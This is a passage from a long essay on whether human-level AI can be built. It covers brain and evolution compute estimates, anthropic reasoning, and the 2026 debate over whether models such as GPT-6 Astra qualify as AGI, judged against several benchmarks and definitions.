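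The bigger gap is software. A machine with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s can use all of them to forecast the weather and have no general intelligence. In modern AI, developers get the software by training, in which a program adjusts itself over a huge number of examples. Training takes far more computation than running the finished program. Carlsmith mentions an image-recognition network that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times more. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to the program that beat Lee Sedol at Go, played about 5 million games against itself in training. A developer with a brain-sized computer might therefore be able to run an AGI but be unable to produce one. Estimates of the brain's FLOP/s also don't indicate what kind of training would work.

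### Two arguments from evolution

Evolution seems to help here, because it did find the software. Moravec compared AI to flight: birds, bats and insects showed that heavy things could fly long before people managed it. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, found two different arguments in remarks like this. They call one the argument from problem difficulty:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
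2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so is "non-hard" for evolution.
3. If this is non-hard for evolution, engineers should not find it extremely difficult to build a machine with human-level intelligence.
4. If engineers do not find it extremely difficult, they will probably manage it before too long.

"Non-hard" means that evolution does not need extraordinary luck, so that intelligence arises on most planets that have life.

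Shulman and Bostrom accept premise 1 and are willing to grant premise 4. Premise 3 needs a separate reason to think that engineers are at least roughly as good as evolution at this kind of search, such as engineers' record on other problems. That reason could prove too much, because anyone who expects engineers to solve even problems that were extremely hard for evolution has no need for the argument.

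The argument from evolutionary algorithms keeps premises 1 and 2 but replaces the other two with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to carry out, within a human timescale, as much selection as natural evolution did in producing human intelligence. The selection would be done by a genetic algorithm, which generates many random variants of a program, tests them, keeps the best and varies those again. If so, engineers could produce intelligence this way without needing to understand it.

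### The price of replaying evolution

Engineers would not have to repeat all of evolution. For example, computers run on mains electricity, so engineers need not reinvent the chemistry that supplies cells with energy. Shulman and Bostrom therefore start with the first nervous systems, which appeared less than a billion years ago. Most of the computation in a genetic algorithm usually goes into testing the variants, and here a test means running a creature's brain to see how well it copes. So the number to estimate is how many neurons were alive at any one time.

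There are about 10¹⁹ insects in the world. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, they would have 10²⁴ in total. This is a high estimate, since most insects are smaller than fruit flies. Multiplying by ten to cover every other animal gives 10²⁵ neurons. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming began there were fewer than 10⁷ of them, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons between them.

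To fit a billion years into one, the simulation has to run 10⁹ times faster than life. This is the same amount of work as simulating 10²⁵ × 10⁹ = 10³⁴ neurons at normal speed. The remaining question is how many operations a second each neuron needs, and the answer depends on how detailed the model is:

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s in total |
|---|---|---|
| Whole groups of neurons treated together | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ |
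| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| Electrically realistic neuron | 1.2 million | about 10⁴⁰ |
| Neuron divided into many compartments | about 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | about 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ |

Shulman and Bostrom published a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. The upper end agrees with their inputs, but the lower end is a thousand times too low. To get 10³¹, each neuron would have to use only a thousandth of an operation per second, or one operation about every 17 minutes, and all the models they describe use more than that. They may have twice applied the thousandfold reduction that comes from grouping neurons.

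Correcting the figure strengthens their conclusion. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote performed 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and they estimated that ordinary computers became ten times more powerful every 6.7 years. At that rate, a century would multiply computing power by about 10¹⁵, to 10³¹ FLOP/s. That is almost exactly the low end they published, so their claim that even a century would not close the gap was barely true for that estimate. With the corrected figure of 10³⁴, the computer of 2112 would still be a thousand times too slow.

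Engineers who evolved intelligence in a simulation could use much less computation than replicating natural evolution would take, because natural evolution wasn't directed at intelligence. Much of it went into things like the contest between parasites and immune systems. It also kept producing mutations that had always been fatal, and it often selected against bigger brains because they use more energy and take longer to mature. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether avoiding all this would reduce the computation needed by 5 orders of magnitude, 10 or 25. The simulation may also need extra computation to model an environment, though probably one much simpler than the physical world. They doubted that the overall reduction would be large enough for the argument from evolutionary algorithms to succeed.

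Computing has since grown faster than they assumed, but mainly because companies bought more of it. The performance of AI chips per dollar has improved by 49 per cent a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI, or tenfold in just under six years, which is close to the old rate. Emberson calculated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total AI computing capacity has grown much faster, by about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Colossus 2 is still several trillion times too small for the replay of evolution that needs the least computing. If its capacity grew 3.3 times a year, it could reach the required size in about 25 years, but unless chips improved faster than they do now, its owner would have to spend several hundred million times as much on them.

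### What every observer would find

Both arguments rely on premise 2, but the evolution of intelligence on Earth is poor evidence for it. Suppose evolving intelligence takes so much luck that it happens on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. The intelligent beings on that planet would find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence evolved on nearly every planet with life. The other planets would have no one to observe that intelligence had failed to evolve. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only some situations contain observers.

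Philosophers disagree about how to correct for it. Suppose a thousand planets have life, and two hypotheses seem equally likely at first. The easy hypothesis is that intelligence evolves on all of them, and the hard one is that it evolves on exactly one.

Under the self-sampling assumption, observers should reason as if they had been picked at random from all the observers in some reference class, such as evolved intelligent beings. On either hypothesis, all such beings find that intelligence evolved on their own planet. This finding therefore doesn't favour either hypothesis, and the probability of the easy hypothesis stays at 50 per cent.

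Under the self-indication assumption, an observer's own existence is also evidence for hypotheses that imply more observers. If every civilisation has the same population, the easy hypothesis implies a thousand times as many observers as the hard one. The odds become 1,000 to 1 in favour of the easy hypothesis, and its probability rises to about 99.9 per cent.

Under the self-indication assumption, premise 2 is almost certainly true, and hardly any scientific evidence could change that. Suppose the alternative is that intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. On this view, even someone whose evidence favoured that alternative by a trillion trillion to one should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence evolves more easily. The assumption also implies that if there is any chance that the world contains infinitely many observers like us, it certainly does. Some philosophers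 accept these consequences. Others think that a method that can outweigh nearly any observation must be flawed.

Even the self-indication assumption favours intelligence that evolves fairly reliably but slowly, rather than as easily as possible, perhaps combined with some later obstacle that keeps civilisations from spreading through space. Under this assumption, we count only observers who see what we see, which includes a planet that took 4.5 billion years to produce a civilisation and a sky with no sign of anyone else. Few observers would see that if intelligence arose quickly everywhere.

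### Octopuses, crows and the age of the Earth

Someone who rejects the self-indication assumption can still learn from the details of evolution. Observers will always find that every step leading to themselves took place, but they won't necessarily find clever animals on other branches of the evolutionary tree. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation, which humans did not need. If it seems equally likely that echolocation exists on 1 per cent of the planets with observers or on all of them, discovering that bats have it makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first.

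Intelligence of a sort has also evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems and good memories, and they use tools. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and those of elephants about 100 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to fetch a bucket of food out of a tube. So getting from a primitive nervous system to memory, learning and tool use does not seem to require extraordinary luck.

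This evidence has gaps. Octopus brains may work in a way that cannot lead to human-level intelligence, much as chess programs play superbly without being a step towards conversation. All these animals also inherited neurons from the same ancestor, so if neurons evolved only through extraordinary luck, finding them in crows too is no evidence that they evolve easily. Luck may also have helped mammals and birds later, if the asteroid that killed off the large dinosaurs 66 million years ago gave both the chance to evolve bigger brains, though this would hardly explain the octopus. No other living species has reached the human level, perhaps because it is hard to reach, or because the first species to get there drives its rivals to extinction.

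The timing of evolution at first seems to count against premise 2. Evolution took roughly 4 billion years to produce a scientific civilisation, and Earth can support life for about 5.5 billion years in total. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that this suggests intelligence is rare. Nobody knows how long evolution typically needs to produce intelligence, and there is no reason for that to be close to the time a planet stays habitable. If it typically needed much less time, intelligence would probably have appeared on Earth long ago. If it needed much more, nearly all planets would become uninhabitable before intelligence evolved, but the few where it did evolve would have histories much like Earth's. Carter concluded that evolution probably needs much more time than a planet typically has.

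However, the same reasoning limits the number of lucky steps. A step is hard if it would normally take longer than the whole habitable period. Hanson compares evolution to people who each have one hour to pick a series of locks by trial and error. The few who succeed spend about as long on a hard lock that would normally take ten hours as on one that would normally take a million years, because anyone who took longer than the hour failed. The time left over tends to be about as long as the time spent on each hard lock, so if a lot of time is left, there were probably few hard locks.

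In the simplest version of the model, if a planet has to complete *n* hard steps within a period *T*, then the chance that a successful planet has finished by time *t* is

(*t*/*T*)ⁿ

Earth had about 1.1 billion of its 5.5 billion years left, so *t*/*T* is 0.8. With seven hard steps, 0.8⁷, or 21 per cent, of successful planets would finish this early. With a hundred steps, about two in ten billion would.

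The formula limits the number of hard steps but not how hard each was, so one sufficiently improbable step could leave the universe almost empty of intelligent life. Where the hard steps were matters a great deal, because engineers can skip the origin of life and of complex cells if those were the hard ones. The model implies that there was very probably no more than one hard step in the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the argument from problem difficulty survives the objection, with moderate support under the self-sampling assumption and strong support if the self-indication assumption is added.

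### How the models of 2025 and 2026 compare

Today's leading models are artificial neural networks, which are programs with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Their developers trained them rather than emulating a brain or replaying evolution. In training, the network predicts the next piece of a text, and a method called backpropagation calculates how to change every parameter to reduce the error slightly. Developers then train the network further, partly by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding success.

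Grok 4's training run, the largest for which Epoch AI gives a figure, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. According to New York Times figures cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, over fifty million times as much as the company's first GPT model in 2018. This is plausible given the hardware. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports that OpenAI's president told an interviewer the company had used more than 100,000 chips. If each sustained 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the run would have lasted about four months. Smaller runs can also produce leading models. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, cites a statement by Anthropic that most of its 2026 models used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, though a commenter points out that the biggest ones may have used more.

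The comparable total for a brain is its speed multiplied by the length of time it runs. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 10²⁴ FLOP by age thirty. A year-long replay of evolution lasts about 3 × 10⁷ seconds.

| Computation | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training GPT-1 (2018) | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| Thirty years of a brain, over Carlsmith's main range | 10²² to 10²⁶ |
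| Training most of Anthropic's 2026 models | up to 10²⁶ |
| Training Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Training GPT-6 Astra (2026) | nearly 10²⁷ |
| Replaying evolution, cheapest and dearest neurons | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |

On Carlsmith's central estimate, training GPT-6 Astra took about a thousand times as much computation as a person's brain performs in thirty years. Replaying evolution, even in the version that needs the least computation, would take about 300 trillion times as much as training Astra.

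Running a trained model takes far less computation. A network performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models, but a model that used 100 billion parameters per token and wrote 50 tokens a second would need 10¹³ FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's main range. If those guesses are roughly right, these models can already converse and write programs with no more computation than the lowest plausible figure for a brain.

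The hardware side of Bostrom's case has therefore held up well, since computers have passed every estimate of the brain's power that he considered. Moravec was also largely right that computing power would determine how fast AI advanced. The computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold every year since 2020, and the models have improved enormously. But their abilities do not rise in step with computation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI broke with its habit of making each generation about a hundred times larger when it released GPT-5 in 2025, after the big GPT-4.5 had disappointed people. Better training methods account for part of the progress.

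Bostrom was less accurate about the software. In 1998 he wrote that backpropagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but did not scale well, and he looked to neuroscience for something better. He imagined a machine that would learn as a child does, through cameras, microphones and perhaps robot limbs. Instead, developers used backpropagation to train networks with billions of parameters, mostly on text. He had also worried that the brain might depend on a hugely complicated inborn structure, which programmers would have to copy. Networks that start with a simple, repetitive structure and random parameters have now learned to use language, so machines don't need such an inborn structure for language at least, even if children do.

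Shulman and Bostrom's argument from evolutionary algorithms remains untested because nobody has computers anywhere near powerful enough. The progress of the last decade better fits their other argument, which did not specify a method. Backpropagation is an example of the efficiency gains they could not estimate. A genetic algorithm makes random changes and tests which ones help, while backpropagation calculates a useful change for every parameter at once.

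But today's models learned from text written by people, whose brains had already evolved and whose cultures had spent thousands of years working out mathematics, law and medicine. The 10²⁷ FLOP is the computation used to learn from that text, not the computation needed to discover intelligence without examples. For the same reason, the models' success is poor evidence that intelligence evolved easily.

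## How general are the systems of 2026?

A working AGI would be the most direct evidence that people can build one, and some researchers and executives say one already exists. Critics answer that today's models still fail at things a child finds easy. The leading models do some cognitive tasks far better than people and others worse, so whether they count as AGI depends largely on how the definition treats their weaknesses.

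### The argument in *Nature*

The best-known case that AGI has arrived is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in February 2026. The paper uses a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. It requires both breadth, meaning competence in fields as different as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within each, so a pocket calculator does not qualify because it has only depth.

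Chen and colleagues then make an inference to the best explanation. We infer that other people understand from what they say and the problems they solve. No single test is decisive, but the evidence accumulates. Chen and colleagues apply the same method to large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three tiers of evidence. The first is roughly Turing's test, with basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues judged that the models of early 2026 had reached the first two tiers, and they do not require the third, which hardly any human reaches.

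The first tier is the easiest to check. In a Turing test reported in March 2025, interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be the human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they chose the actual people. Turing had predicted that interrogators would be wrong about 30 per cent of the time.

In extracts printed in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Chen and colleagues answer most objections by comparing models with people. Models produce confident falsehoods, but people do too, and they have false memories. Models need far more examples than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. Models have no bodies, but Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent for communicating almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Chen and colleagues grant that models do not form their own goals, and compare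 them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked.

The answer about chess works only if the game stays the same. Training time doesn't matter to someone who needs a chess player today, but it does to an employer whose business changes every few months. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* also doubts that the comparison with people is fair, since no human has a model's memory or its supply of data and energy. The commenter likens it to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's, and announcing that we have achieved flight.

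Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, puts the arrival of AGI even earlier, with the first large language models. In his view, those models were barely articulate, but people could ask them to attempt almost anything because predicting the next word takes so much knowledge of the world. This view treats generality as separate from level of ability, so a system can be general and still mediocre.

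### Is behaviour enough?

Several replies to the article say behaviour is the wrong kind of evidence. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as comparable black boxes. Scientists do not fully understand how human minds produce behaviour, and they have no alternative explanation that leaves out intelligence. Engineers built language models, however, and know the principle they work on: training adjusts them statistically to predict the next token. Vannacci thinks this principle already explains what the models do. He would accept that a machine had general intelligence only if there were evidence that its known mechanism could not fully explain its behaviour.

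It is hard to see how any machine could meet that standard. Even an emulation of a human brain that behaved just like a particular person would show no evidence of intelligence under Vannacci's test, because a program its makers had written would account for everything it did. People can also know the principle of training without knowing what training has produced. A model that correctly predicts the last line of a new proof must somehow have worked out the proof, and "it predicts tokens" does not explain how. Bergen, one of the four who wrote the *Nature* article, admits that "we do not understand why we were successful". Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, argue that people who call the models "just next-token predictors" still have to justify the word "just".

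The philosopher Tim Maudlin has a better version of the objection. Shoppers can usually recognize real fruit at a glance, but a glance would not be enough if they knew that many people had spent years making convincing imitations. Companies have trained their models on human writing, so writing that sounds human is weaker evidence of intelligence when it comes from a model. This objection is reasonable for conversation, but it applies much less when a model solves a problem that no human had solved, because there was no solution to imitate.

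A related suspicion is that models only fill in gaps between examples they have seen. One commenter on Leiter Reports holds this view and adds that most human work, including science, is the same. Another replies that when inputs can vary in a great many ways, almost any new question lies outside the earlier examples, so the distinction between filling gaps and going beyond them stops being useful.

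*No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (Feser, 2026) compares the models to stage magicians, whose methods could never produce real magic however good the show. Like Searle's Chinese room, the argument concerns whether the machines are really intelligent and leaves open what they can do.

Two other philosophers' objections do concern what the machines can do. Will Conner suggests that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively, and he finds the comparison with the Oracle hasty. Daniel Story points out that Chen and colleagues are inconsistent, because they define general intelligence by what humans can do but call it bias when critics bring up the human tasks that need a body. Conner's point matters most for Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument, which is about agents, because a system that only answers questions has no effect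 unless someone consults it.

The longest reply is *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus. They say that AGI originally meant robust competence in unfamiliar settings, and that high scores on benchmarks (fixed tests) are poor evidence of such competence because developers can train for them. They cite Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that fooled some judges in a Turing test years before modern language models existed.

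In one experiment, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. Their ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, the people often lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while the models tended to give a confident rating, even when the input stated the uncertainty. This is good evidence that similar answers can come from different ways of judging. The difference would matter most in cases unlike those tested.

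### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, told journalists it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He thought people might later say that AGI was created "about this time", perhaps with this model. A few days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, whose major partners include OpenAI, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

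Neither man said what he meant by AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI field, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed for AGI. It found no generally accepted test. For some older tests, including Turing's, it could cite only results from earlier GPT models. Evidence is available for the more recent tests, but they lead to different conclusions about Astra.

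### Learning an unfamiliar game

François Chollet, a computer scientist, argues that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, regardless of the skills it already has. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs his tests, therefore defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

Its test ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, puts the system into small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover what each action does, work out the goal and reach it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation first tried the games on about 500 members of the public, not chosen for their skill at puzzles. People can solve all the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by players who finished it.

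Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9 per cent with a set-up that uses OpenAI's own features. The standard software gives every company's model the same simple interface, and between moves the model keeps only the notes it has chosen to write down. OpenAI's features preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compress the record when it gets long. The two scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. At the setting that produced the 99.9 per cent, Astra scored 54.8 per cent with the standard software.

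With OpenAI's features and the maximum reasoning setting, Astra beat the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels and used about half as many actions on average. ARC Prize says it had expected machines to keep needing more actions than people even after they could finish the games.

ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to pass with the standard software. But human players don't lose their train of thought after every move, so the higher score is arguably the fairer comparison with people. The gap also makes it unclear whether intelligence should be attributed to the model or to the model plus its software. The ranking of the leading models depends on the answer. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100 per cent with OpenAI's features and 70.3 per cent without them, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard software with 81.2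 per cent.

Progress was very fast. ARC Prize reported scores of 7.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and 30.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 later that month. Part of the later jump came from software, since OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 could have beaten Opus 5 with different settings. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted general-purpose settings as fair, but not software made for the test. Even on the standard software, though, Astra scored far higher than either model had in July.

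ARC Prize calls this meaningful progress but is "not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most of life lacks. An older test in the series, ARC-AGI-2, shows how far a system can get on one kind of puzzle without being general. Test-takers must work out the rule behind a set of coloured grids, and the designers kept only puzzles that at least two untrained people had solved. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24 per cent on the private puzzles. In 2026 the winner scored 91.25 per cent. The same year, a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.7 per cent on the public leaderboard, though a network that small could not hold a sensible conversation or do a job.

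### Doing paid work

According to Information Age, OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This definition suggests a test, but Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects that what counts as valuable depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward, and that the definition leaves out care and ethical judgement.

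*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on real projects that freelancers had been paid to do, and counted how often the agent's result was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. So GPT-6 Astra, which Brockman associated with the AGI era, fell well short of OpenAI's own definition of AGI, even on work that needs only a computer. Fable 5.2 also failed on more than half the projects, though its score was more than 16 times the best score of October 2025.

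Brockman had stressed Astra's ability to operate a computer, often at superhuman speed. OpenAI reported a score of 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests this ability. Since about one task in four may be wrong, a user has to check them all, which makes the speed less useful.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete and how reliably. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and tests which of those tasks the model can complete. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, and the 80 per cent horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times out of five. In August 2025, GPT-5's 50 per cent horizon was a little over two hours and its 80 per cent horizon was about 25 minutes.

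The leading models of late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but they are far from reliable. If a project has ten steps that must all succeed, and the model gets each one right 80 per cent of the time, it completes the whole project only about 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰). An agent that can notice and repair its mistakes will do better, so its success rate depends heavily on how easy the mistakes are to notice.

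### Matching an educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require an AGI to at least match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They adapted the tests that psychologists use on people, covering abilities such as reasoning, memory and perception, and combined the results into a score on which 100 per cent means AGI. The leading systems of 2025 solved roughly half of these often simple tests and did worst at storing new long-term memories. Astra has no published score on these tests.

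In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale that rates AI systems separately on breadth and performance. At its lowest general level, "emerging", a system equals or somewhat exceeds an unskilled person over a wide range of tasks. The researchers placed the chatbots of the time at this level. "Competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult, "expert" means in the top 10 per cent of skilled adults, and there are two levels above that. The scale is more informative than a yes or no answer, but it has no obvious place for a model whose mathematics is far above expert level and whose ability to interpret images is below competent.

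Such models are now normal. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against picturing intelligence as a line along which machines advance. They think AI is likely to be "strange", with superhuman abilities in some areas and subhuman ones in others. This counts against the line from amoeba to village idiot to Einstein that Yudkowsky used to show how small the human range is. There may be no single moment when a machine passes the village idiot, because it may surpass Einstein in one area while still falling short of the village idiot in another.

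Kelly and colleagues at Google (2026) tested models on *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. They built it from questions that some model had already got wrong, so it should make models look worse than they are in general. Even so, the five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 per cent when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, so they are not yet reliable even on questions people find easy.

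### Solving what nobody had solved

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's collection of research-level problems that professional mathematicians find very hard and whose answers a computer can check. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. In September 2026, Astra solved 97.6 per cent of a revised version, including the last problem that no model had solved. Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguished the best models from one another.

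Those problems had known answers, but AI has also helped to solve one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude, the company's AI, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it.

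Quattrociocchi and colleagues had dismissed earlier AI proofs partly because the problems, which came from a list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, might have stayed open only through obscurity. The Riemann hypothesis is too well known for that objection to apply. The result also belongs in the third tier of the *Nature* argument, which its proponents did not think AGI required. Because Alpöge guided the machine, the result is evidence about a person and a machine working together, though the machine did a great deal of the work.

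One system may not be able to do everything reported in the news. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The AGI Society notes that an internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and that Astra helped to formalise and check it. Treating the best results of several models as the work of one overstates how general any existing system is.

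Marcus and Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, set a much stricter standard in a bet at the end of 2024. They listed ten tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, mastering almost any new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and converting mathematical proofs of any kind into a form a computer can check. They also include writing books of Pulitzer Prize quality and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. The forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes Marcus as saying, when Astra was released, that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded at any of the ten.

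Astra's work on Navier–Stokes and its scores on ARC-AGI-3 come close to two of these tasks, although the first covers only one proof and the ARC-AGI-3 games are much simpler than commercial ones. Forrester fairly objects that several of the ten tasks describe superintelligence. The list includes writing a Pulitzer-quality novel, writing an Oscar-quality screenplay and making a Nobel-quality discovery. Almost no human has done the first, and nobody has done all three. A system could therefore fail the test and still be as general as any person.

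| Standard for AGI | How GPT-6 Astra does |
|---|---|
| Can attempt an open-ended range of tasks (Agüera y Arcas) | Passes, as much weaker models did |
| Breadth and depth like an individual human's (Chen and colleagues) | Passes, as earlier models did by their account |
| Scores 100 per cent on an educated adult's abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No published score; the best systems of 2025 got about half |
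| Acquires any human skill as efficiently as a human (ARC Prize) | Passes on small games, with OpenAI's software; unproven elsewhere |
| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Fails: about 21 per cent on freelance projects |
| Completes eight of ten tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | Fails: Marcus knew of no successes |

### What present methods may lack

For premise 2, the abilities still in doubt matter more than whether current systems are called AGI. Machines can now converse, write programs, do research mathematics and learn the rules of a small unfamiliar game. The sceptics' strongest remaining arguments are about learning over long periods, reliability, perception and physical skill.

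Their record is a reason for some caution. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said in an early 2022 interview that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains it. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year. Also in 2022, Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, just before several years of rapid progress. The claim by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that models struggle with long chains of reasoning is also out of date, at least for mathematics. But a failed prediction about one task does not refute the broader diagnosis behind it, and some of the diagnosis has held up better.

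Continual learning is the clearest gap. Training fixes a model's parameters, and ordinary use does not change them. Within a task, a model can learn from what it has just read or tried, and software can save its notes for later. But a new employee absorbs hundreds of small lessons in six months without writing them down. On ARC-AGI-3, preserving Astra's reasoning between moves was a partial remedy, raising its score by more than 35 points. But the games are short, and none of the tests described here follows a model through months of a job.

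LeCun has a mathematical argument about reliability. A language model writes one token at a time. Suppose that each token has a small chance *e* of taking the answer off course, that these chances are independent, and that the model never recovers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

If *e*, the chance of an error at each token, is one in a thousand, and the model never recovers from an error, a 1,000-token answer is right 37 per cent of the time and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000 attempts. Models would then almost never get long answers right, and could not prove the Riemann hypothesis. But the assumption that they never recover is weak, because models now reread their work, notice errors and start again. When they write proofs in Lean, the computer also rejects any step that doesn't follow.

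Most work has no such checker. No program can verify that an obituary is fair or a business plan is wise. The argument therefore doesn't prove that the method is hopeless, but it helps explain why machines can do extraordinary mathematics and still fail at most freelance projects. The news experiment is consistent with this explanation, since a model that is confident on thin evidence may be less likely to check its work.

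The models are weak at perception but improving. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. A commenter on Leiter Reports says that in early 2026, models asked to draw a possum and label five parts of its body drew the animal well but placed the labels more or less at random, with "ear" pointing to a foot. Another commenter blamed the way developers had attached vision to models built for language, and expected them to fix it within one to three years. If so, it is an ordinary engineering problem. LeCun thinks the problem is more fundamental, and that machines need to learn how the world works largely from video and other sensory data.

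Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist whose Yale Review essay *Jagged Intelligence* is about this kind of unevenness, has long warned against giving machines tests designed for people. A person who passes a law exam can almost certainly read a street sign and remember yesterday's meeting, so examiners don't check. The same can't be assumed of a machine, and usually only the abilities that have a benchmark are checked. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* proposes a partial solution, a test in which a human judge designs whatever tasks they like and doesn't reveal them in advance. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, said he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

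Physical skill is the least tested of the four. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected in 1970 that machines would soon be able to grease a car and have a fight, as well as read Shakespeare and tell jokes. The "coffee test", often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to go into a stranger's home and make a cup of coffee. The benchmarks on which Astra has excelled include no physical tasks like these.

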